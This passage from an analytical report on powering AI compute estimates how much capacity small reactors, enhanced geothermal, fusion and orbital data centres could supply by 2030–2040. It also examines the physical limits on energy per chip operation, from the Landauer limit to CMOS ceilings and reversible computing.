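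Licensing comes next. The Department of Energy authorised these test reactors, but a company that wants to sell power generally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 2025 executive order required the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Even a quick licence doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. NuScale had an approved design when it and a group of Utah utilities cancelled their project in November 2023. The estimated cost had risen to $9.3 billion for 462 MW, or $20 per watt.

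Fuel has also caused delays. Conventional reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while many of the new designs need 5–20%. Until recently, Russia was the only commercial supplier of that fuel. TerraPower, which is building a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming, moved its start date from 2028 to 2030 for this reason. Ontario avoided the problem by choosing a 300 MW design that uses ordinary fuel. The province approved four of these reactors in 2025 for C$20.9 billion, about US$12–13 per watt, and expects to finish the first in 2030.

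At $12–13 per watt, a reactor would add about 40% to the cost of a data centre like New Carlisle, compared with about 10% for gas generators. AI companies might accept the higher cost because a reactor can last 60 years. Their contracts are some evidence of how much nuclear power they expect and when. Google's deal with Kairos Power covers 500 MW by 2035, and Amazon and X-energy are aiming for 5 GW by 2039.

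### Enhanced geothermal

Ordinary geothermal plants need a place where hot water already flows underground, but enhanced geothermal systems create that flow. A company drills two wells into hot, dry rock, turns them sideways, fractures the rock between them, and pumps water down one and up the other. The hot water drives a turbine and then goes back underground to be reheated.

Flow rate largely determines how much power a well yields. In 2024 Fervo Energy, the leading company in the field, ran a 30-day test at Cape Station in Utah and reported a peak of 107 kg of water per second. If the plant cools that water by 130 °C and turns 17% of the heat into electricity, both of which are illustrative values, then:

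107 kg/s × 4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 130 °C × 0.17 ≈ 10 MW

Fervo's own figure for the well was also just over 10 MW. The company's pilot plant in Nevada, which has supplied Google since 2023, produces about 3.5 MW, so the flow from a single well has increased greatly.

Drilling has also become faster and cheaper. Fervo Energy reported in February 2024 that its cost per well had fallen from $9.4 million to $4.8 million across the first four horizontal wells at Cape Station, and in 2025 it drilled a well 4.8 km deep in 16 days. At $4.8 million per well, a pair of wells that yields 10 MW would cost about $1 per watt, not counting fracturing, pumps and the surface power plant. Fervo drilled 15 wells in the year before the 2024 test. If half of them produce 10 MW each, that pace adds 75 MW a year. Adding 1 GW a year would take about 200 wells annually.

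Cape Station's headline capacity overstates the power it can deliver, especially in hot weather. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, lists the project's first generator with a maximum capacity of 53 MW but a net summer capacity of only 28 MW. Pumps use some of the output, and hot weather makes air cooling less effective. At the same ratio, the whole 500 MW project would deliver about 265 MW on a hot afternoon, when a data centre's own cooling needs the most power.

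Fervo's dates have held up fairly well, slipping by about six months, a small delay for a new kind of power station. In 2024 the oil industry magazine JPT reported that the first 70 MW would be running by 2026. EIA listed the first unit as starting in June 2026, but in its first-quarter results Fervo Energy (2026) put first power in the fourth quarter. The company now expects about 100 MW by early 2027 and the next phase in 2028 (Fervo Energy, *Fervo's flagship next-generation geothermal development*).

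Much of the early power will go to other customers, mainly the utility Southern California Edison (Fortune, 2026). But in September Fervo Energy (2026) announced that Google would buy 396 MW from Cape Station in 2028, possibly for a data centre in Utah, with an option that would bring the total to nearly 1 GW by June 2030. It is not yet known how quickly the rock around Fervo's wells will cool at full flow. Three years of results from a small pilot are encouraging, but a plant has to run for decades, and if wells cool early the company will have to keep drilling to maintain its output.

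### What "gain" means in fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Gain is energy out divided by energy in, and its value depends on where one measures each.

- Target gain, used for laser fusion, is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the fuel target.
- Plasma gain, or Q, used for magnetic fusion, is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma, the hot gas of charged particles in which fusion takes place.
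- Plant gain is the electricity a whole plant generates divided by the electricity it uses. A plant has something to sell only when this exceeds 1.

At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, the lasers use far more electricity than the energy they deliver to their target. They aim 192 beams at a fuel capsule a few millimetres across. *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) reports that in December 2022 NIF became the first facility to get more energy from a target than the lasers had delivered, and that the lasers need about 300 megajoules (MJ) of electricity for each shot. The Polish institute IFPiLM lists the later shots, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, describes the April 2025 record.

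| Shot | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Target gain | Fusion energy ÷ electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| July 2023 | 2.05 MJ | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 | 2.9% |

The last column still counts heat. A power station would turn perhaps 40% of it into electricity, so for the best shot:

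plant gain = laser efficiency × target gain × heat-to-electricity efficiency ≈ 0.007 × 4.13 × 0.4 ≈ 0.012

NIF would therefore get back about 1% of the electricity it used. Physics World puts consumption higher, at 400 MJ a shot, which would make the result slightly worse. Most of the shortfall comes from lasers based on 1980s technology. With a 10% efficient laser, a target gain of 25 would be enough to break even. But producing a gross 1 GW would also take about 290 shots of 8.6 MJ every second, and in 2022 the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, was still asking whether NIF could manage more than one a day.

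NIF exists mainly to study nuclear weapons, so its operators have never tried to run it as a power station. They have reduced the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while they refurbish worn optics. A planned upgrade to 2.6 MJ could raise the yield above 30 MJ. Budil estimated that a laser power plant was probably a few decades away.

The conversion for magnetic fusion is similar. Suppose the heating system is 50% efficient and the plant turns 40% of all its heat into electricity. Plant gain is then 0.5 × 0.4 × (Q + 1), where the 1 is included because the heating power also comes out as heat. A Q of 1 gives a plant gain of 0.4, and the plant breaks even at a Q of 4. At a Q of 10, plant gain is 2.2, before subtracting the electricity for magnets, cooling and pumps.

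### Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company, is building a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma in place with magnets. Tokamaks have decades of published research behind them, and the company's main innovation is stronger magnets made from high-temperature superconductors. Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says its demonstration machine, SPARC, should comfortably pass a Q of 1 because the design aims for more than 10. CFS has tested 13 of SPARC's 18 main magnets and found them nearly identical, which answers outside physicists' most common objection, that nobody could build such magnets. However, SPARC hasn't yet made a plasma, and it has no turbine, so even complete success would leave the question about a full plant open.

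In August 2026 the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) called its demonstration reactor, SPARC, "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Fusion Energy Base says construction should finish in early to mid 2027. In 2021 CFS promised net energy by 2025, and in 2024 it still planned to start SPARC in 2026. Its first power plant, ARC, would produce 400 MW near Richmond, Virginia, from the early 2030s, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). Google has agreed to buy half of ARC's output, and the Italian energy company Eni has signed a contract worth more than $1 billion.

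Helion, in Washington State, has a more unusual machine and a much earlier target date. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* explains how the machine works. Magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma at each end of a long tube and fire the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million km/h. The rings merge, magnets compress them, and fusion heats the plasma further. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the machine needs no steam or turbine.

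Helion's approach depends on how much electricity the coils recover. Its latest prototype, Polaris, can store 50 MJ for each pulse. If the coils recover 95% of that, as Helion claims is possible, fusion has to make up only 2.5 MJ. At 85%, it has to make up 7.5 MJ, three times as much. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, agrees that direct recovery would be a real advantage if it works.

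John Slough, whose research led to Helion but who has since split with the company, thinks the plasma will become unstable and lose its magnetic field before enough fusion takes place. Karl Lackner's group in Germany disputes Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, because collisions transfer heat between the two. Helion answers both objections by saying that its pulses end before the instabilities grow or the nuclei cool. Measurements from Polaris could settle the dispute, but Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) also quotes the French physicist Timothée Nicolas, who considers Helion's assumptions "wrong by orders of magnitude" but admits to being pessimistic about every fusion company.

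Helion reported that Polaris ran on deuterium and tritium in January 2026 and reached 150 million °C, according to POWER. Fusion requires a high temperature, but reaching one does not show that a machine can produce net electricity. Helion is also building a smaller machine to study how the rings form and merge, according to GeekWire, so its engineers still have questions about the first stage of the process.

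Helion has a poor record of meeting its target dates. In 2015 its chief executive expected net energy gain within three years, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*. The company later expected Polaris to show net electricity as early as 2024, and then to generate at least some electricity by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). It has published no result that confirms net power. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft with 50 MW from its first commercial plant, Orion, and faces financial penalties if it fails. In July 2025 it still promised electricity by 2028 (Helion, 2025). Its website now promises only "initial operations" that year, and Neuhauser reports that a Helion executive has ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030.

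Even if Orion opens on time and runs at full power, it would supply only about a twentieth of New Carlisle's capacity. It would matter for AI mainly as proof that Helion can copy the machine. Carter thinks a pilot fusion plant is feasible in the 2030s. But any plant that burns deuterium and tritium will also have to breed its own tritium, which barely exists in nature, and withstand years of neutron bombardment.

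### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre would place chips in space, next to the solar panels that power them. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a panel receives 1,361 watts per square metre almost continuously. Manufacturers rate panels in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, and a panel in Texas averages about 20% of its rating, so the same panel in orbit would produce nearly seven times as much. The data centre would need few batteries, no grid connection and no approval from local residents.

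Demonstrations of orbital data centers have been tiny so far. The startup Starcloud put a satellite with a single H100 into orbit in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027 for Project Suncatcher, which has studied a formation of 81 satellites linked by lasers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, applied to US regulators for an "orbital data center system" in January 2026, according to Bain & Company. The application covers up to a million satellites. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's prediction that within five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year.

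**Heat.** Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and in a vacuum a satellite can shed it only by radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^−8 × area × temperature^4

Temperature is in kelvin, and emissivity, about 0.9 for a good radiator, compares the surface with a perfect emitter. For 1 GW and a radiator at 60 °C, or 333 K:

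- Each face radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10^−8 × 333^4 ≈ 627 watts per square metre.
- It absorbs about 50 watts of heat from the Earth if it stands edge-on to the sun, which leaves about 575.
- Two faces shed about 1,150 watts per square metre of panel.
- The area is 10^9 ÷ 1,150 ≈ 870,000 square metres, or 0.87 km².

The radiator area would be about 1.5 km² at 20 °C and about 0.7 km² at 80 °C, so chips that tolerate hot coolant could roughly halve it. The solar panels for 1 GW, at 22% efficiency, would cover 3.3 km², nearly four times as much as the radiators. The radiators' weight is a harder problem than the lack of air for cooling, which is a common objection to computing in space. At an assumed 5 kg per square metre, the radiators alone would weigh over 4,000 tonnes, and their pipes would have to survive years of small impacts without leaking.

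**Launch.** Google's engineers based their estimate on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which weigh about 20 kg per kilowatt of power. Musk has suggested 10 kg, which would be hard to achieve with existing hardware because Nvidia's GB200 rack weighs about 11 kg per kilowatt without solar panels or radiators. At 20 kg per kilowatt, a 1 GW system would weigh 20,000 tonnes. *Orbital AI Data Centers Face 18x Cost Reduction Challenge* (2026) gives a current launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, so launching that system would cost $72 billion. At Google's target of $200 per kilogram, which it thinks possible by the mid-2030s, the launch would cost $4 billion.

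Google compared launch with the cost of electricity on the ground. Over a satellite's five-year life, $200 per kilogram works out at about $91 per megawatt-hour, between the $60 that a large customer pays in Texas and the $180–220 for on-site gas. The comparison leaves out the price of the satellite itself. A fuller version is:

break-even launch price = (ground cost per kW − satellite cost per kW) ÷ kg per kW

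The buildings, cooling and power equipment for a data center on the ground cost about $17,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips, according to Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*. If they last fifteen years, a satellite that lasts five should be compared with only a third of that cost, about $5,700 per kilowatt, plus five years of electricity. The satellite costs below are assumptions and exclude chips and launch.

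| Ground electricity | Satellite costs $5,000 per kW | Satellite costs $10,000 per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh | $165 per kg | None, even with free launch |
| $200 per MWh | $470 per kg | $220 per kg |

The lower row makes orbit look better than it is if the $17 already includes on-site generators. Either way, the satellites have to be cheap as well as the rockets. Older estimates were more favorable to orbit. The Space Review's *Prospects for orbital data centers* set the break-even price of a Falcon 9 launch at $20 million, or over $1,100 per kilogram. More recent analyses put cost parity further off. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground today and will still cost about 1.5 times as much in a decade, while Nishball and colleagues expect the costs to match in the late 2030s.

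Proponents reply that chips cost more than power. Futurum Group puts the cost excluding chips at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, and expects Nvidia's next systems to add about $100 per watt in either place. Including chips, orbit costs $175 per watt and the ground $117, a difference of 50% instead of more than fourfold. A company with chips but no electricity might pay the difference. A gigawatt of chips would cost $100 billion, or $20 billion a year if written off over five years, so the extra $58 billion for orbit would be worth paying if it saved about three years of waiting.

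But because these chips are expensive, failures also cost more. Radiation can flip bits in memory and gradually damage circuits. Google tested its chips in a proton beam, and the memory began to behave irregularly only at nearly three times the dose Google expects shielded chips to receive over five years. This is good evidence on cumulative damage, but it comes from a laboratory and covers one type of chip.

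Repair looks like the more serious difficulty. During Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B, faulty chips and their memory caused 220 interruptions, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the run's 16,000 chips failing each year. On the ground, a technician can restart or replace the part. If every such fault in orbit were permanent, more than a third of the chips would be lost after five years. Many faults clear with a restart, so the true loss would be smaller, but an operator would still have to launch spares or accept declining capacity. Training also needs very fast links between all the chips, whereas each satellite can run inference alone, so inference would suit orbit better.

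Launch capacity limits the growth of orbital data centers for now. SpaceX flew about 165 Falcon 9 missions in 2025, which could have lifted 0.14 GW in total at 17 tonnes per flight. Launching 300 GW a year, in line with Musk's figure of a few hundred gigawatts, would take about 80 flights a day of Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, assuming 10 kg per kilowatt and 100 tonnes per flight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* considers it very unlikely that even a tenth of new capacity will go into orbit in the next few years.

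### Gigawatts by 2030, 2035 and 2040

To estimate how long a technology will take to grow from a first plant to a national supply, a forecaster needs its starting size and doubling time. World solar capacity doubled about every two years between 2000 and 2010, growing from 1.2 to 40 GW. That rate would be hard to match with reactors or geothermal fields, which take years to build.

The upper figures below are based on company dates, capacity doubling every two years, and the generous assumption that all the power goes to data centres. The starting points are 0.65 GW of small reactors in 2030 (Wyoming and Ontario), 1 GW of geothermal in 2030 (Google's option with Fervo), 0.4 GW of fusion in 2032 (ARC), and an assumed 1 GW in orbit in 2032, in line with Bain's view that orbital data centres could begin scaling in the early 2030s. The lower figures for reactors and geothermal are based on these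 starting points arriving three years late, capacity doubling every four years, and data centres getting half the power. Three years is longer than Fervo, TerraPower or CFS has slipped so far, but none of them has finished. The lower figure for both fusion and orbit is zero because the physics or the economics may fail.

| GW reaching data centres | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small modular reactors | 0–0.6 | 0.5–4 | 1–20 |
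| Enhanced geothermal | 0.1–1 | 0.7–6 | 2–30 |
| Fusion | 0–0.05 | 0–1 | 0–6 |
| Orbital data centres | 0–0.1 | 0–3 | 0–16 |

All four technologies together would supply less than 2 GW in 2030 even if the companies meet their own dates. That is under 3% of the lowest estimate of AI's power capacity that year, so a forecast for 2030 can leave them out. The upper figures for 2035 add up to about 14 GW, less than half the capacity AI data centres had in 2025.

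The figures for 2040 depend almost entirely on the doubling time. Starting from 1 GW in 2030, geothermal would reach 32 GW by 2040 if it doubled every two years and 10 GW if it doubled every three. Orbital capacity could also grow faster than the table shows, because satellites are built on assembly lines and a reusable rocket can fly again within weeks. The first good reasons to raise the orbital figures would be a launch price that customers actually pay and a year of output from a satellite with more than a few chips.

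## How to estimate the computation obtainable from each joule

Efficiency improvements account for a little over a third of the growth in AI compute, and how long they can continue depends on the minimum energy an operation needs. At 1.09 GW, the first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle can perform 1.24 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, so each operation takes about 0.8 picojoules (1 pJ is 10^-12 joules). The two buildings that Epoch AI added in October lower the average to 0.77 pJ. Colossus 2 needs about 0.6 pJ if its cooling and losses add 40%. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of civilisation-wide computing, uses a round 10^12 operations per joule for current hardware, or 1 pJ each.

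All of these figures are for chips running at their rated peak speed. At 40% utilisation, an operation at New Carlisle uses up to 2 pJ.

### Where the energy goes

Epoch AI worked out how a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems divides its power at peak load. The servers need 1.53 times as much power as the processors inside them, all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site needs 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The product of these factors is 2.44, so the processors use about 41% of the site's power.

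| Use | Share of site power |
|---|---|
| Processors | 41% |
| Rest of the servers | 22% |
| Network switches and other IT equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 29% |

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a higher share for the processors, 50–60% in the largest companies' data centres. Efficient cooling explains part of the difference, since the same calculation gives 48% with Amazon's 20% overhead instead of 40%.

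A more efficient processor also needs less cooling, so processors account for about 57% of site power when the overhead is divided among the parts of the IT equipment. Halving the energy a processor needs for the same work would therefore cut the site's power by 29% and give 1.4 times as much compute per joule. Any claim about a single component needs this conversion to show the effect on the whole site, but most announcements omit it.

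Servers use much of their energy to move data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give typical figures of about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 pJ to send one bit across a chip, and 5 pJ to read one bit from main memory. Reading an 8-bit number thus takes about 40 pJ, fifty times what New Carlisle uses for an entire operation. To keep the energy per operation low, a chip must use each number many times after fetching it. According to NVIDIA's specifications, its new Rubin chip can read 19.2 trillion bytes and perform 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so it must use each byte in about 900 operations to keep its arithmetic units busy.

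Training on large batches of text makes that fairly easy. It is much harder for a chatbot answering one user, because each of the model's parameters is used in only one multiplication and one addition per piece of text. Reading memory alone then takes 20 pJ per operation. The earlier estimate of 5 × 10^10 operations per joule for a free chatbot also works out at 20 pJ per operation. The exact match is partly luck, because operators serve many users at once to spread the energy used to read memory among them.

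### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. The argument takes four steps:

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.
2. Resetting the bit to 0 whatever it held before leaves one possible state, with an entropy of zero.
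3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T to the entropy of the surroundings, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, this gives 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. New Carlisle's 8 × 10^-13 joules is 280 million times as much.

The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it, but the work of refrigeration cancels the saving. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and uses an estimated five times the physical minimum. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature. Adding that work brings the minimum back to exactly kT ln 2 at room temperature, and real refrigerators need several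 times more work. The bit could still use far less energy than ordinary electronics, though a single bit is far from a complete processor.

### Why most of the gap is out of reach

Comparing an operation with one erased bit makes the operation look somewhat less efficient than it is, because each operation switches many transistors. Ho and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each multiplication. An 8-bit multiplier needs about four times as many transistors. Real chips also need control circuits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as the multiplication itself should need.

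The gap is even wider when the unit of work is larger. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI hardware's energy use at 10^19 to 10^20 times the thermodynamic limit. This is largely because the paper counts energy per token, a short piece of text that takes around 10^12 operations to generate, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much hardware can improve.

Reliability also requires energy. Random thermal motion can push a stored bit over an energy barrier E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the bit stores no information. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second. At that rate, in this simple model, a barrier of 40 kT would produce about 60 errors a second, and 60 kT would produce one every three months. A barrier of 60 kT is 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, or 87 times the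 Landauer limit, and an ordinary transistor turns nearly all of this energy into heat each time it switches.

Wires dissipate far more than this. Charging and then discharging a wire dissipates energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues give a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre and estimate that current chips have around 240 nanometres (nm) of wire for each transistor. At 0.7 volts, that length of wire dissipates 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Shrinking the transistor reduces this energy only as far as it shortens the wire, because capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007.

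Lowering the voltage would save energy in both transistors and wires, and for decades chipmakers did so with each generation of chips. They stopped in the mid-2000s because further cuts would have caused too much leakage, noise and unreliability, according to CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*. In theory a transistor can switch at as little as 0.036 volts, but one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 is needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to push enough current through for the transistor to switch quickly.

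Some of the energy AI chips use today goes toward running them faster, and operators can already save energy by giving up some speed. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured three AI chips under different power limits and found that each was most efficient in the middle of its range. At high limits, power rose faster than clock speed. At very low limits, the power that a chip and its server use regardless of workload cancelled out the savings.

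### The ceiling for present transistors

Ho and colleagues combined these costs to estimate the best efficiency that CMOS, the technology in nearly all processors, could ever reach. Their model has two terms:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

They assumed at least one wire per switch and gave each quantity a range for a highly optimised future chip doing 4-bit arithmetic.

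| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. (The paper gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but this error is small compared with the range used for switching energy.) To compare the ceiling with the H100's 16-bit performance, the authors divided it by 16, because the size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The result was 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The range within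 one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's figure.

For 8-bit operations, the same ceiling is about 8.5 × 10^-16 joules per operation. That is 300,000 times the Landauer limit and about 900 times less than New Carlisle uses. Conventional chips could therefore provide something like a 900-fold improvement out of the possible 280 million-fold, including whatever data centres save on cooling and other equipment.

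The estimate is optimistic because it counts mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from memory, which already takes more energy than the arithmetic in some workloads. It is also specific to digital chips that keep memory separate from logic, don't use engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and don't try to recover the energy stored in their wires. Several lines of research aim to develop chips that differ in one of these ways.

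*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the same work for a minimum of around 0.1 pJ per operation, much higher than the 0.0002 pJ that corresponds to the ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. The higher figure can't be right for low-precision arithmetic, because Nvidia's latest chip already uses less than 0.1 pJ per operation in 4-bit arithmetic.

That chip, Rubin, shows how far the industry has come since the H100 of 2022. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts its power at 1.8 to 2.3 kW, and dividing Nvidia's rated speeds by that range gives:

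| Format | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 1.2–1.6× |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 2.7–3.4× |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | – |

Most of the improvement is in the lower-precision formats. Rubin is still 130 to 170 times short of the ceiling in 16-bit arithmetic and 240 to 310 times short in 4-bit, because going from 16 bits to 4 makes it only about nine times faster instead of sixteen. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further.

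Leading chips have been gaining 30–40% a year in efficiency, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% a year for whole systems. At that pace, a further 150-fold gain would take 15 to 19 years, or 10 to 13 if the true ceiling is five times lower. The ceiling therefore doesn't affect a forecast for 2030, but the slow progress in 16-bit arithmetic is a reason to doubt that efficiency will grow steadily until chips reach the ceiling.

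Forecasters should also be careful with Nvidia's figures for whole sites. The company says a 100 MW "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin chips performs 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or 0.14 pJ each, which is nearly six times better than New Carlisle. But 100 MW allows only 2.5 kW per chip for everything, including cooling, and the chip alone may draw 2.3 kW. With Epoch AI's overhead factors, the figure would be 0.25 to 0.32 pJ. Rubin accepts warm cooling water, so its overhead should be lower than those factors assume, and the true figure is probably between Nvidia's 0.14 pJ and that range.

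### Nanoscale research meant to continue the trend

The transistors on an H100 are about 100 nm apart and have parts far smaller than that. Chipmaking is the nanotechnology that already supplies AI with compute, and most of the research below aims to extend it with new shapes and materials.

**Gate-all-around transistors** are already in production. A transistor's gate is the electrode that turns the current on and off, and wrapping it all the way around thin sheets of silicon reduces leakage. Samsung began making them in 2022, and TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, followed in late 2025. TSMC says chips made with its new process use 25–30% less power than those made with the previous one at the same speed. The remaining obstacles are mainly cost and the number of working chips per wafer.

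**Stacked transistors** come next. In June, IBM (2026) announced a "nanostack" technology that puts transistors on top of one another and fits nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. The layers are staggered like bricks, and IBM Research says that building them requires new fabrication techniques. IBM calls it a 0.7 nm technology, but The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) points out that such names no longer correspond to any physical measurement. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports up to 70% better energy efficiency than IBM's 2 nm technology from 2021, and possible sales within about five years. SiliconANGLE's *IBM says new sub-one-nanometer architecture paves the way for the next decade* (2026) describes the performance gain of up to 50% as a projection. Even the full 70% over five years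 would be only 11% a year, so chip designers would have to find the rest of the usual 30–40% elsewhere.

**Two-dimensional materials** are crystals a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulphide. A gate can control such a thin channel even when the transistor is very short. In 2016 a team led from Berkeley made a transistor with a gate 1 nm long, and in 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 transistors made with two-dimensional materials. It ran at around a thousand cycles per second, a millionth of the speed of an ordinary chip. Manufacturers would need to grow nearly flawless films across whole wafers and connect metal to them without adding much resistance.

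**Carbon nanotubes** conduct very well for their size, which should allow lower voltages. An MIT team built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors in 2019. About a third of nanotubes normally form as metals, which never switch off, so the team had to choose circuit designs that tolerate the few metallic tubes left after purification. Placing billions of tubes side by side at even spacing is still a problem.

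**Three-dimensional stacking** of finished chips shortens the wires between them. High-bandwidth memory is already built this way, and AMD bonds extra memory directly onto some of its processors. AMD says the bonded connections use less than a third of the energy of the solder bumps in earlier stacks. Heat limits stacking, because heat from the lower chips has to escape through the ones above.

**Optical links** replace copper or reduce the electronics needed to drive a fibre. Nvidia's 2025 design puts the optical parts next to the switch chip, and the company says this cuts the power of a 1.6-terabit connection from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 pJ per bit to 6. But even if optical links used all the power in the "other IT equipment" row of the table above, a 70% cut would save less than 9% of the site's electricity, including cooling. Engineers also have to show that a failed laser won't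 require replacing an expensive switch.

**Analogue in-memory computing** aims to reduce the energy used to fetch data. A chip stores each of a model's parameters as the conductance of a tiny device, applies voltages that represent the inputs, and adds the resulting currents on a shared wire, so it multiplies each number where it is stored. In 2023 IBM measured 9.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule on a 64-core test chip made with a 14 nm process. This roughly matches Rubin's on-paper figure despite the much older process, but it covers only the matrix multiplications. Analogue devices drift and add noise, converting signals to and from digital form uses energy, and large models need far more storage than test chips have. Training is harder still because it constantly rewrites the parameters.

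The brain also keeps memory and processing together. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that it is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware, depending heavily on how many operations one thinks it performs. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a range of 0.001 to 0.1 pJ per operation for devices beyond digital CMOS. This range is a research target, and IBM's test chip only just reaches its upper end.

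### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy than the limit. For now, the more useful part of this idea is recovering electrical charge, because today's chips discard it and dissipate thousands of times the limit.

An ordinary logic gate connects a wire straight to the power supply. Charge rushes in across the full voltage, and resistance turns half of the energy into heat. The other half becomes heat when the gate later connects the wire to ground. A reversible circuit raises its supply voltage gradually instead, so that the voltage on the wire nearly keeps pace and little is lost across the resistance. Charging a capacitance C to voltage V over a time t takes a current of CV/t. If that current passes through a resistance R:

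heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t

Taking twice as long to charge the wire halves the heat. When the supply voltage falls, the charge flows back out of the wire into a resonator, a circuit that stores the energy and returns it on the next cycle. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares this process to a pendulum and an ordinary chip to a hammer.

The logic has to be reversible too. If a gate overwrites its inputs, the circuit loses the information needed to send the charge back the way it came. Designers therefore keep intermediate results and then run the steps backwards to clear them, which doubles the number of steps in the simplest scheme. The extra storage and the resonator also take up chip area.

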